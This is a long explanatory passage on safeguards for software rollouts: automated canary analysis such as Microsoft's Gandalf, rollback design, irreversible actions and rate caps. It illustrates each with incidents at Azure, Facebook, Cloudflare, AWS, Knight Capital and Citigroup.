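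Gandalf also stops blaming a component if fewer than 80% of the servers with a fault received it during its rollout. Finally, it reduces the blame on older rollouts, to as little as a fifth over 90 days. Without this time decay, a new bug that produced a familiar error, such as a timeout, could count against an old release that engineers had already fixed. Removing the decay cut precision, the share of Gandalf's stops that were justified, by 58.8%, while removing the vetoes cut it by 8.7%.

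Once Gandalf identifies a suspect update, a classifier trained on engineers' verdicts on past cases decides whether to stop the rollout, based on how many servers, clusters and customers the fault affects. A fast analysis uses data from the hour before and after each deployment and reaches a decision in about 5 minutes. A slower one takes about 3 hours and covers 30 days of data, so it can catch delayed faults. In one case, servers started crashing a day after an update, and Gandalf still identified which of many updates was responsible.

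Gandalf also depends on engineers' knowledge. They can raise the weight of an error that usually means a bug, or lower the weight of one that is mostly noise. Removing these adjustments for new types of fault reduced recall, the share of bad releases that Gandalf stops, by 73.2%.

Li and colleagues report results for two kinds of rollout in 2018:

| | Software on the servers that host customers' virtual machines | Services that create and manage those machines |
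|---|---|---|
| Reported precision | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| Reported recall | 100% | 99.8% |
| Counts | 155 critical failures caught | 39 stops, 2 of them wrong, and 2 bad releases missed, in over 1,200 deployments |

A precision of 92.4% means that about 1 in 13 stops blocked a good release. If the 155 failures account for all the justified stops, about 13 stops were wrong. For the management services, 2 of the 39 stops were wrong, but nearly 1,200 good deployments went through, so Gandalf wrongly stopped only about 1 good deployment in 580. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have stopped about 58 good deployments, and most of its stops would have been mistakes.

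The recall figures need more caution. The 100% means that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so smaller faults may have got through. The 99.8% doesn't match the counts, since Gandalf stopped 37 bad releases and missed 2, which gives a recall of 94.9%. The 99.8% is roughly the share of Gandalf's approvals that were correct, which would be high for almost any system when few releases are bad.

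Gandalf can still attribute a failure to the wrong release. In one case, a faulty update deleted a folder without any immediate effect. Later, a customer's operating system update failed because it needed the folder, and Gandalf attributed the failure to the customer's update.

### When people overrule the canary

*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes a system that tested each configuration change on 20 servers and then on a full cluster of thousands. It compared measurements, such as how often users clicked on links, between servers with the new settings and servers with the old ones. This canary test took about 10 minutes. According to a summary of the paper on the technology site BestHub, one canary halted a rollout after it detected overflowing logs. In another case, an engineer ignored the canary's rejection, and the change caused crashes through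 a race condition, a fault that depends on the exact timing of events. Because such faults are intermittent, it is easy to mistake a correct rejection for noise.

Google has had similar incidents, in which teams ignored a failed canary and released broken software. Davidovič and Beyer blame distrust of complicated automation. This distrust can be reasonable. If only one alarm in ten is real, as in the example with ten looks, an engineer who overrides every alarm is right nine times out of ten, and each success makes the next override easier. But when the alarm is real, overriding it sends the faulty release to everyone.

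Operators cannot forbid all overrides, because some good changes are supposed to alter the measurements. Where possible, engineers should declare the expected effect before the rollout starts, since a declaration made in advance is easier to trust than an explanation found after an alarm. For example, when an update always restarts servers, Gandalf's users tell the system to ignore restarts.

An override should also let the change move only to the next stage, with the checks still running. For example, at Azure, Gandalf stopped an update to the service that supplies customers with computing power because of failures in another component. The team said from experience that the failures were unrelated, and the release manager bypassed the stop. Gandalf stopped the update again in the pilot regions for the same reason. The team then investigated and found that the update was at fault. A fix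 was in place before customers in those regions complained.

Engineers are also less likely to dismiss an alarm when they can see the evidence behind it. Gandalf shows them which faults occurred, where, and how they compare with the period before the release. Li and colleagues say that experienced engineers were sceptical at first, but that many teams now refuse to move to the next region without its approval. It also helps that most of its false alarms come in the early test stages, where a pause causes little disruption.

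The right balance between catching failures and avoiding false alarms varies by team. A small team may prefer a system that raises an alarm only when the evidence is strong, because it cannot investigate the rest. When Microsoft had to update millions of servers to fix the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws, it set Gandalf to catch as much as possible and assigned enough engineers to investigate every alarm. A team can assess its balance by recording the reason for each override and its outcome. If most overrides turn out to be right, the checks need fixing.

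## Undoing a bad change

Stopping a rollout protects only the machines that have not yet received the change. The others stay broken until someone repairs them, usually most quickly by restoring the previous version. That works only if the operators prepared for it before the release. Some changes also have effects that restoring an earlier version cannot reverse.

### What an automatic rollback needs

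To roll back a change automatically, the system must still have the earlier version and the settings it ran with. A program must detect the harm and link it to the change to trigger the rollback. The rollback command must be able to reach every affected machine, and the old code must be able to read whatever the new code wrote in the meantime.

The trigger often fails when harm starts long after the change. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes such a case from December 2025 in a service that lets companies give staff temporary administrator rights. Engineers were changing its database settings in stages, and each stage looked healthy. The change reached a busier group of servers late on Friday 19 December, but requests began to fail only on Monday morning, probably because few people had used the service over the weekend. Engineers restarted databases and added capacity, which helped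 a little. They began the rollback eight and a half hours after the harm started, still without having linked the failures to the change. Errors returned to normal within two hours.

Engineers can also roll back a change when they only suspect it caused the failure. In *The fix-forward trap*, Chapman (2026) describes teams that work on a correction for hours because it always seems nearly ready. Suppose a rollback takes 10 minutes and a correction takes 60. Trying the rollback first saves 50 minutes if the latest change is the cause and wastes 10 if it is not, so it saves time on average when the chance that the change is to blame exceeds one in six. If other engineers work on the correction during the rollback, a wrong guess wastes even less time. Chapman also lists adding capacity as a quick remedy, but in Microsoft's case its partial success may have delayed the rollback.

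A rollback also takes time. AWS suggests going back in batches of up to a third of the servers, the same limit as for a release. If each batch takes 4 minutes, rolling back the whole service takes 12. Keeping the old version running on a second set of machines cuts this to the time it takes to redirect traffic, but the operator pays for twice as many machines until the rollout is over. When a release is automatically rolled back in one place, AWS advises teams to consider rolling it back elsewhere too, even where customers have noticed nothing.

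### Changing a data format in two releases

According to AWS, the most common reason Amazon's teams cannot roll back is a change of protocol, the format in which programs store or exchange data. AWS's main example is a service that switches from storing records in XML to storing them in JSON, both text formats.

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example makes this move in one release. The old version reads and writes only XML, while the new one writes JSON and reads both. The shop takes 100 orders a minute and runs the new version on a quarter of its servers for two hours. Those servers write 3,000 of the 12,000 new orders in JSON. A customer who looks up one of these orders has a three in four chance of reaching an old server, which cannot read it. The errors appear on the old servers, so a canary comparison may make the new version look better.

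Rolling back makes this worse, because then no server can read the 3,000 orders. The operators could restore the database to its state before the release, but that would erase all 12,000 orders placed since, including the 9,000 that were fine. Otherwise, they must write and run a conversion program during the outage.

AWS avoids this by splitting the change in two. It calls the first release "Prepare" and the second "Activate".

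| Version | Reads | Writes | Effect of going back one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the original | XML | XML | |
| 2, Prepare | XML and JSON | XML | Safe, because no JSON exists yet |
| 3, Activate | XML and JSON | JSON | Safe, because version 2 can read both |

Going from version 3 straight back to version 1 is still unsafe, so AWS teams usually wait a few days between releasing versions 2 and 3, until they are confident they will not need version 1 again. They also confirm that every server has version 2, because many release tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, and a server that missed version 2 would fail on the first JSON record it read. The developers can remove the code that reads XML only after another program has rewritten every old record in JSON.

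Changing a single number can cause the same problem. Two servers may send each other a signal every 5 seconds to show that they are running, and close the connection if none arrives in time. If a release changes the interval to 10 seconds, the old servers will disconnect the new ones. Instead, a first release should make every server tolerate a 10-second gap, and a second should lengthen the interval.

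Changes like this are hard to spot by reading code, so AWS tests both the upgrade and the rollback. Engineers put the new version on about half of the test servers, then on all of them, then reverse the process, with realistic traffic throughout. Each stage lasts long enough for every scheduled job to run at least once. Two of Amazon's earlier test systems missed such faults because the old and new versions never ran side by side. One had a single server per service, and the other updated all its servers at once.

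Some changes need only one release. Developers can add a field without a Prepare step if servers ignore fields they do not recognise and keep those fields when they save a record. A small service that can close for an hour at night might also convert all its data at once, provided someone has written and tested the reverse conversion.

AWS's method assumes that both versions work correctly. If version 3 writes wrong prices in valid JSON, a rollback prevents further mistakes but leaves the wrong prices already in the database.

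### A saved version with the same fault

Azure Front Door is Microsoft's network for delivering websites and applications from more than 210 locations around the world. Until October 2025, a customer's settings change reached every location in 5 to 10 minutes. It rolled out in stages, with a health check at each. When the rollout finished, the system saved the new settings as the last known good configuration.

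That saved copy was itself faulty on 29 October, according to Microsoft's account of the outage, *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025). A particular sequence of settings changes, made across two versions of the management software, had produced data that the servers could not handle. The servers loaded the data and passed every health check, then crashed during a background clean-up step that ran once the new settings were in use. By then the rollout had finished and the faulty data had replaced the good copy.

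InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025) quotes Microsoft's first explanation, that a software defect had let the change bypass the safety checks. The December account points to a different repair, because in it the checks ran and passed, but the system reported success before the risky work was done.

Engineers blocked further changes at 17:30 UTC and began to deploy a last known good configuration at 17:40, but according to InfoQ the outage lasted until 00:05. Neither account explains where that configuration came from. Each server keeps a local store of customer settings in a form it can load quickly, and restarting from that store took about an hour. According to *Azure Front Door*, a follow-up by Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), a defect in the recovery process discarded the store, so the servers had to rebuild the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers, which took about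 four and a half hours.

A system should not mark a version as good until that version has run for longer than the slowest likely failure takes to appear, and it should keep several older versions. Microsoft shortened the wait by making servers finish all processing, including clean-up, before they report success. It says this kind of fault now appears within 10 seconds at each stage. Operators can also return to any saved version with one click, and some of Microsoft's own critical services now run on separate servers with day-old settings.

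The extra caution slowed customers' changes, which took about 45 minutes to spread after the outage and still took about 20 minutes in March 2026.

Microsoft also added a separate process to each server, called the "Food Taster", that loads new settings before the processes that carry traffic do. In a January 2026 drill, engineers gave it faulty settings. It crashed, and the update stopped within about 5 seconds without affecting customers. Because the engineers designed the fault themselves, the drill is better evidence that the Food Taster contains crashes than that it catches every kind of fault.

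### Repair tools that depend on the broken system

On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command cut the connections between all of Facebook's data centres. The command was meant only to measure spare capacity on the company's private network, and a bug kept a checking tool from blocking it (Facebook, 2021). Facebook's smaller sites run DNS, the system that turns names such as facebook.com into network addresses, and each site stops advertising itself to the rest of the internet when it cannot reach the data centres. That is sensible when a single site has a bad connection, but this time all of them withdrew at once and nobody could find Facebook's servers.

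The engineers could not reverse the command from their desks because both the normal network route to the data centres and the separate emergency route were down. Many of the tools for investigating outages needed DNS. According to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021), staff also lost their email, and their door badges stopped working. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where strict security delayed them and the equipment was designed to be hard to alter even in person. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes put the outage at more than seven hours.

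Reconnecting everything at once could have caused new failures, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and would have surged back. Facebook's staff restored the load gradually, which they had practised in drills that took whole regions offline, though they had never practised losing the network between regions. Facebook considered slower recovery an acceptable tradeoff for better everyday security. That is a reasonable defence of strict access controls, but a weaker defence of an emergency route that failed together with the main one.

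Cloudflare's engineers had a similar problem in 2025, when the company's own security products locked them out. A team can look for such loops by listing what each repair tool needs, including the network, DNS, the login system and staff chat. If an outage could remove anything on the list, the tool needs another way to work. Facebook's experience suggests testing that alternative with the main system switched off, since the two may share a dependency that nobody has noticed.

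### Machines that cannot receive the repair

Staff had to repair many of the crashed CrowdStrike computers by hand, because a computer that keeps crashing as it starts cannot download a corrected file. Such a machine has to be able to restore itself, for example by returning to its old file if a trial of the new one does not finish. Another design restores the old settings unless an engineer confirms the new ones within, say, 10 minutes. This suits network equipment, because a change that cuts the engineer off also prevents the confirmation, so the equipment undoes the change. It does not help with faults that appear after the engineer has confirmed the change.

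Some Azure gateways, which connect customers' own networks to Microsoft's cloud, recovered by themselves from an outage on 30 September 2026. According to a later entry in Microsoft's *Azure status history*, the gateways run in redundant pairs, and an update restarted one member of each pair at a time. The system marked the first as healthy before it had its settings back, so the update moved on to the second, and then neither could fetch its settings. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, the gateways applied locally stored copies and reconnected. A shorter wait would have ended the outage sooner, but a brief network delay would then sometimes make gateways return to old settings.

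### Effects that a rollback cannot reverse

An effect is reversible if the operator still controls the thing that changed and still has the information needed to restore it. A timeout setting meets both conditions. The operator no longer controls a payment that has reached another bank or an email that someone has read, and no longer has the information needed to restore a permanently deleted file. Even reversible effects can outlast the change that caused them. Cloudflare reverted a faulty change in February 2026 but spent most of the six-hour outage restoring customers' settings.

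A company can refund a wrong charge or send a correction, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment. Preventing that kind of harm requires safeguards that are in place before the action happens.

Delayed execution holds an action in a queue for a while before carrying it out. Suppose a program makes 20 payments a minute and holds each one for 15 minutes. If staff notice a fault after 10 minutes, they can cancel the queue and no wrong payment leaves. If they notice after 25 minutes, 200 payments have gone. In general:

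irreversible actions = actions per minute × (minutes to detect − minutes of delay)

The result is zero when detection takes less time than the delay, so the delay should be longer than detection usually takes. A delay does not suit messages that are useless when late, such as login codes.

With recoverable deletion, one program hides a record and a different program permanently removes it after perhaps 30 days. The account that hides records must not be able to remove them, or one mistake could do both. The method uses extra storage, and it needs an exception for personal data that the law requires a company to erase.

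A system can also check whether anything still uses an item before destroying it. In December 2025 an automated process replaced security keys that Azure's management service was still using. Microsoft reports that this disrupted its China cloud for about nine hours and its US government cloud for about three. Replacing the keys made the old ones useless, so engineers had to repair the service. Microsoft plans to block the replacement of keys that are in use.

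Separate backups protect against deletions that nobody notices in time. A live copy of a database is no substitute, because it repeats the deletion within seconds. The backup should need different credentials from the live system, so that the same script or stolen password cannot destroy both. With nightly backups, a company can lose up to a day of data, and 12 hours on average. Restoring a 10-terabyte database at 500 megabytes a second takes about five and a half hours. Staff should also practise recovering individual records, because restoring the whole database discards every good change made since the backup.

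All of these measures need someone with emergency access who can cancel the queue or open the backup at any hour. Drills should include the people who will be on duty, since the expert who wrote the instructions is least likely to need them. Drills can also test whether services keep working without the broken system. In February 2026 Microsoft simulated the complete loss of Azure Front Door, and Tiwari and colleagues report that critical Azure services switched to their alternatives with no effect on traffic.

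### A ten-minute test for reviewers

To check whether an organisation can undo its changes, a reviewer can ask which of last month's changes could not have been undone within ten minutes, and why. The time runs from the decision to reverse the change until the last affected machine or customer is back to normal. Ten minutes is an arbitrary limit, but Microsoft chose it as the recovery target for Azure Front Door, and a complete outage of that length uses just under a quarter of the monthly downtime allowed by a 99.9% availability target.

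1. Collect last month's changes from every route, including scheduled jobs, permissions and data deletions.
2. Group them by kind and take the most recent of each. Even a company that makes thousands of changes a day may have only a few dozen kinds.
3. For each one, ask the team to show the saved earlier version, the command that restores it, and the names of those who may run it.
4. Reverse the change on a test system that holds data written since the release, and time it.
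5. Try again with the login system and the main network unavailable.
6. Record the reason for each failure.

For the online shop, the results might look like this:

| Change | Time to undo | Reason | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New delivery prices | 1 minute | | None needed |
| New checkout version | 12 minutes | Three batches of servers, 4 minutes each | Keep the old version running until the rollout ends |
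| Deletion of an unused database column | 6 hours | The data exists only in a backup | Stop using the column first, then delete it a month later |
| New login keys | 1 hour | The old keys no longer work | Accept both sets for a week |
| Discount email to 40,000 customers | Impossible | Customers have the email | Send it to 400 people first and hold the rest |
| New router settings | 1 minute, or hours if the network is down | The command travels over the same network | Restore the old settings unless someone confirms the new ones |

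The fifth step matters because the router change would have passed if the reviewer had done nothing but ask the team. Teams also tend to remember how long a rollback took when it went well.

A change that fails the test may still be worth making, but a kind of change that fails every month should be redesigned. The results also help engineers choose between a rollback and a correction during an incident. In a Microsoft outage on 10 March 2026, the rollback finished more than five hours after engineers had identified a resource shortage. Microsoft then trained staff on which situations they can quickly roll back. If a team reports no failures, the reviewer should ask about emails and deletions, since almost every organisation has both.

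## Capping how much an automated process can do per unit of time

A payment script can fail without a new release, so a canary would not catch it, and a rollback cannot recover money that has left the bank. Operators can set a rate cap in advance to limit how much the script does before somebody stops it. The cap works even against faults that nobody foresaw, because it restricts the number of actions whether or not they are correct.

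### Four kinds of cap

| Cap | Example | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per unit of time | A script may close at most 20 accounts an hour | A slow error that nobody notices |
| Largest share changed at once | An update may take at most 10% of servers out of service | A faulty update that reaches every server, one batch after another |
| Capacity floor | No action may leave fewer than 70 servers running | A faulty change that leaves the servers running |
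| Circuit breaker | If a script closes 15 accounts in an hour, it stops until a person restarts it | Harm that looks like normal activity |

A rate limit makes a process wait and then lets it continue, while a circuit breaker halts it until someone has looked.

A share cap and a floor protect against different failures. Suppose a service has 100 servers and needs 70 of them at its busiest. A 10% share cap lets an update take out 10 servers at a time. If a power failure has already removed 25, the cap still allows the update to take 10 more, leaving 65, which is too few for peak load. A floor of 70 would allow only 5. But when all 100 servers are running, the floor alone would let a bad update break 30 at once.

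Operators should calculate a percentage limit from the full size of the fleet. If a program may remove 10% of the remaining servers at a time, it can stay within its limit through ten removals and still leave only 35 servers out of 100.

### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. The bucket holds up to b tokens, and each action uses one. The system adds r tokens per unit of time until the bucket is full. When it is empty, further actions wait or fail. In any period of length t, a process can use at most the b tokens it starts with and the r × t that arrive, so

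actions ≤ b + r·t

The burst size b lets the process handle sudden demand, and the refill rate r sets its long-run pace. Counting actions and resetting the count every hour gives weaker protection, because a script limited to 45 actions an hour could take 45 at 1:59 and another 45 at 2:00.

Amazon uses token buckets for EC2, its server rental service. According to AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*, a typical read-only request draws on a bucket of 100 tokens, which refills at 20 a second. For starting and stopping servers, AWS adds a second bucket that counts the servers affected. One request to launch 1,000 servers empties it, and so do four requests for 250 each. If AWS counted only requests, a single request could start or stop a very large number of servers. A cap should therefore count whatever causes the harm, such as servers, accounts or dollars.

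### Deriving the cap from a tolerable loss

Let c be the cost of one wrong action, L the largest loss the operator can bear, and T the time it takes to stop the process. In the worst case every action is wrong, so the number of actions in time T must not exceed L/c. That gives

r = (L/c − b) / T

If a wrong action costs $50 and the tolerable loss is $5,000, the operator can tolerate 100 wrong actions. If the bucket holds 10 actions and the process takes 2 hours to stop, the refill rate r is (100 − 10)/2, or 45 actions an hour.

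The stopping time runs from the first wrong action and includes noticing the problem, finding someone with access and halting the process. If that takes 10 hours at night, the cap falls to 9 an hour, so a process that runs around the clock needs a lower cap at night or someone on call.

When legitimate work needs more than 45 actions an hour, the operator can change one of the other quantities. Cutting the stopping time to one hour doubles the cap to 90, as does holding each action in a queue for an hour. Raising the cap to 200 without changing the other quantities raises the possible loss to $20,500.

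The calculation is cautious when only some actions are wrong, but such faults take longer to notice. If one action in ten is wrong and nobody notices for 20 hours, the process can take up to 910 actions, 91 of them wrong, and lose $4,550, which is close to the limit.

### The Cloudflare outage of 20 February 2026

Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes. Cloudflare announces these prefixes to other networks so that traffic for them comes to its machines. If it withdraws an announcement, visitors can no longer reach the customer's service. Removing a customer's prefix used to be a manual job, which engineers replaced with a scheduled task as part of the Code Orange repair programme.

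The task queried Cloudflare's address database for the blocks awaiting deletion. Cloudflare explains that the request contained the name of the filter, "pending_delete", but no value for it. The server applied the filter only when it found a value, so it returned every customer's blocks, and the task began deleting them all. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, writes that he first assumed the engineers had left out the filter, a mistake he has seen several times. They had included it, but not in the form the server required.

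Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not a task that changed customers' data automatically, and its test data was not realistic enough to expose the fault. A server that rejected an empty filter would have prevented the outage, and Cloudflare plans to make the format of such requests stricter.

The task started at 17:56 UTC. Cloudflare learned of a problem at 18:13, when one.one.one.one, the website for its public DNS service, began to fail. It declared an incident at 18:18 and called in the responsible team at 18:21, and an engineer stopped the task at 18:46. In 50 minutes the task had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer blocks, or 22 a minute. At an even pace, it would have withdrawn about 370 by the time staff noticed and the other two thirds while they looked for the cause. The other customers were unaffected because the task worked through its list gradually,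 at a rate that would have taken a little over three hours to finish.

Recovery was uneven because the task had damaged customers' settings to different degrees. Most affected customers had lost only the announcement, and from 19:19 Cloudflare advised them to switch it back on themselves through its dashboard. Engineers had restored about 800 address blocks by around 20:20. For the other 300, the task had also deleted the records linking each block to a Cloudflare product, so customers could not restore them through the dashboard. Engineers had to resend those records to every machine in the network and finished at 23:03. Some customers could restore only part of their addresses. Cloudflare gives the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, although its timeline shows 5 hours and 7 minutes between the first withdrawal and the last repair.

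Hochstein argues that clean-up is always dangerous because nobody is ever completely sure that something is out of use, but that leaving old material in place is also risky.

Cloudflare's planned remedy includes a circuit breaker that will block further changes from reaching the network when monitoring detects withdrawals or deletions happening too fast or too widely. Signs that customers' own services are failing could also trip it. The breaker depends on a redesign in which Cloudflare copies the contents of the address database and releases each copy gradually, whereas until now every edit has taken effect at once. The drawback is that customers may be unable to change their addresses during an outage. Cloudflare's May 2026 report on the finished repair programme does not mention this circuit breaker.

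### Why reaching the cap must raise an alarm

If Cloudflare had limited the task to 20 withdrawals an hour, with a bucket size of one, the task could have withdrawn at most 17 blocks in 50 minutes (1 + 20 × 50/60, rounded down) instead of 1,100.

That figure assumes staff would still have stopped the task after 50 minutes, but they noticed it only because one of Cloudflare's own websites broke. If that happened at around the 370th withdrawal, a task capped at 20 an hour would have taken more than 18 hours to get there, with the first customers offline the whole time. The blocks would have been unreachable for a combined total of about 3,400 hours before any repair began, compared with roughly 3,000 in the whole of the real incident. In practice, customers would have complained long before then. But slower harm is harder to notice, and a cap that takes effect without alerting anyone can make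 an outage longer.

The system should therefore alert staff when a process reaches the cap. A task that tried to withdraw 22 blocks a minute would have hit the limit at its second attempt, within seconds of starting, and an alert then would have come about 17 minutes before the website failed. If staff had then taken the same 33 minutes to find and stop the task, it would have withdrawn about a dozen blocks. The alert should also give the number of actions waiting, so that staff can distinguish a queue of 4,300 withdrawals, which is plainly an error, from a queue of three, which may be normal on a busy morning. Staff will ignore the alert if ordinary work reaches the cap every day.

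### The Amazon S3 outage of 28 February 2017

People can also do too much too fast when they run powerful tools by hand. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), staff at Amazon's storage service, S3, were investigating a slow billing system when one of them ran a command to remove a few servers. The employee was following an established procedure but entered one of the inputs incorrectly, and the command removed far more servers than intended.

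The extra servers supported two other parts of S3, the index that records where every object in the region is stored and the system that assigns space to new objects. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, and S3 could not serve requests while they restarted. Amazon had not fully restarted either system in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had become much larger in that time, so the restart and its safety checks took longer than expected. At 12:26 p.m. customers could again retrieve some of their data, and S3 was back to normal at 1:54 p.m., 4 hours and 17 minutes after the command. For the first two hours Amazon could not update its status page properly, because the page's control panel depended on S3.

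Amazon then changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity.

A floor on the number of servers is a stronger safeguard than a limit on how fast they can be removed. Suppose the index had 1,000 servers and needed 700. A tool that removed 10 a minute would break it after half an hour, which gives staff time to react but doesn't guarantee that they will. A floor would stop the removals at 300 even if nobody was watching. It has to cover every system that relies on the servers, since the 2017 command was meant for billing but damaged other systems. Someone also has to keep the floor up to date. If traffic grows and the index needs 850 servers, a floor of 700 will let a mistake overload it.

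### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of unwanted trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, describes the incident.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

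In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, and reused the switch that had once turned the old function on. It installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the switch set reached that server and started Power Peg, which had no working counter to stop it. From 212 customer orders it produced about 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

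Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had Power Peg, so they began running it too.

Knight had several limits, but none of them stopped the orders. One limited each order's price to within 9.5% of the market price, but it did not limit the number of orders, and it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Another set a $2 million limit on the account that received the unexplained trades, but Knight had not connected this limit to the system that sent orders. Knight checked for erroneous orders before they reached the router, so no check compared what went into the router with what came out. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies at one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

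Knight relied on people to watch its positions. Its main monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, sent no alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing at the opening, but they could not quickly tell where the trades came from because the account mixed trades from several sources. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

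The unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. A $2 million limit that blocked orders would have stopped the router in about a second, and even a $200 million limit would have stopped it within a minute and a half.

Such a block was already a legal requirement. The SEC had adopted its market-access rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. It requires them to block orders that would exceed preset capital or credit limits, both for each customer and for the firm as a whole. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), brokers must also reject apparent duplicates and orders that are too large or too far off in price, whether singly "or over a short period of time". That last phrase makes the rule a rate limit, and Knight's case shows why it is needed. Knight's trades averaged about 100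 shares each, so a size check on single orders would have flagged little.

Knight had reviewed its compliance with the rule, but the review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk traded on test data by mistake, and it had corrected only the system involved. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, in the first case brought under the rule.

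### Choosing what trips a circuit breaker

The simplest trigger is an unusually high count. Suppose customers ask a company to remove an average of 4 address blocks an hour, and the requests are independent. A breaker that trips at 12 an hour would halt legitimate work about 8 times a year, and one that trips at 15 would do so about once in six years. Real requests come in clusters, for instance when a customer with 30 blocks closes its account, so operators should check a proposed threshold against a year of their own records.

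A limit on a ratio can work better than a limit on a count when activity varies a lot. A broker may send ten times as many orders on a hectic day as on a quiet one, but the number of shares it sends to the exchanges should never be far above the number its customers asked for. Setting a breaker on that ratio would not have required anyone to predict how busy 1 August would be.

A circuit breaker can also respond to effects, such as customers' services going offline. This detects harm from a process running at its normal rate, but only after some harm has occurred, and the signal may be wrong.

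AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an automatic safeguard that removed too much capacity. On 20 October 2025, Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic among servers, began using new servers before their network settings had arrived. Health checks then failed on working equipment, so the automation repeatedly removed equipment and put it back. The extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered another safeguard that took capacity in whole groups of data centres out of service. Some applications had too little left to handle their traffic. The connection errors stopped after engineers turned off this second safeguard at 9:36 a.m. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

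After a breaker trips, a person should restart the process, initially at a reduced rate. If the process restarts automatically ten minutes after each trip, a faulty script can do a little more harm each time.

### Caps that are too high to matter

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking supervisor, describes a mistake at a London-based Citigroup company on 2 May 2022. A trader who meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares entered one worth $444 billion. The order system produced 711 warnings in a pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and 646 were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss without reading them all.

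The FCA, which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, says Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion of the basket and let $189 billion through to a selling program. The system had no hard limit on an order's total value, although the equivalent desk in New York had one. The limit for a single company's shares was $2 billion, about 34 times the value of the whole basket the trader intended, and Citigroup later cut it to $250 million.

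The selling program limited the damage because it was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day. When the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order about 15 minutes later, the program had sold $1.4 billion, less than 1% of the amount it had received. The firm's monitoring did not help, because one team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and another team, covering for absent colleagues, did not react to 284 alerts about oversized ones. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million.

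Amazon's EC2 limits are also too high to protect most customers from their own mistakes. AWS says the limits are meant to keep the service running well and share it fairly. A customer can permanently shut down 1,000 servers at once and another 20 every second, so a faulty script could destroy 5,000 servers in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. AWS has a much tighter limit on withdrawing customers' own IP addresses, allowing one withdrawal and then one more every ten seconds. Even that limit would have allowed Cloudflare's task to make about 300 withdrawals in 50 minutes.

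An operator can find caps that are too loose by comparing each one with the busiest hour of the past year. If that hour saw 12 deletions, a cap of 2,000 offers little protection. Caps can also stay too high after a temporary increase. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, lists firms that raised a limit for the day and had no procedure for lowering it again. It recommends testing whether hard blocks trigger. For soft blocks, which staff can override, it recommends that staff record why they released an order and that a supervisor review the reasons.

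### Caps that slow recovery

A cap also slows the repair of a fault unless its designers make an exception. If Cloudflare's hypothetical cap of 20 an hour also applied to restoring blocks, restoring 1,100 of them would take 55 hours. EC2 has a milder version of this problem. After the first 1,000 servers in each case, a customer can temporarily stop 20 a second but restart only 2 a second. Stopping 5,000 servers by mistake therefore takes under four minutes, but restarting them takes 33 minutes.

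Operators can cap harmful changes tightly and their reversal more loosely, but removing the cap on recovery altogether can cause a second failure. In Amazon's October 2025 outage, the system that manages its physical servers lost contact with them, then tried to reconnect to all of them at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out and rejoined the queue, so the system made no progress. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting parts of the system, and by 5:28 it had recovered.

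The limits then caused "request limit exceeded" errors for many customers who tried to launch new servers. Engineers did not finish lifting the limits until 1:50 p.m., more than nine and a half hours after imposing them. AWS plans to improve a related mechanism so that it limits new work according to the length of the queue, which should loosen the cap automatically as the backlog clears.

### When one action is too many

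The same outage began with a single deletion. An automated system keeps the list of network addresses where customers can reach DynamoDB, an Amazon database service. Three copies of one program apply new versions of this list, called plans. One copy was running very late and applied an old plan over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old plan because it was out of date, which removed every address for the region's main entry point. Customers could not connect properly for almost three hours.

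Any rate limit that allowed one deletion would have allowed this one. Under the formula, if a wrong action costs $20,000 and the tolerable loss is $5,000, L/c is 0.25, so even one action is too many. Such actions need a person's approval, a delay long enough to cancel them, or a check on their result. A floor requiring each entry point to keep a minimum number of addresses would have worked here. AWS turned off the automation worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protections against applying wrong plans.

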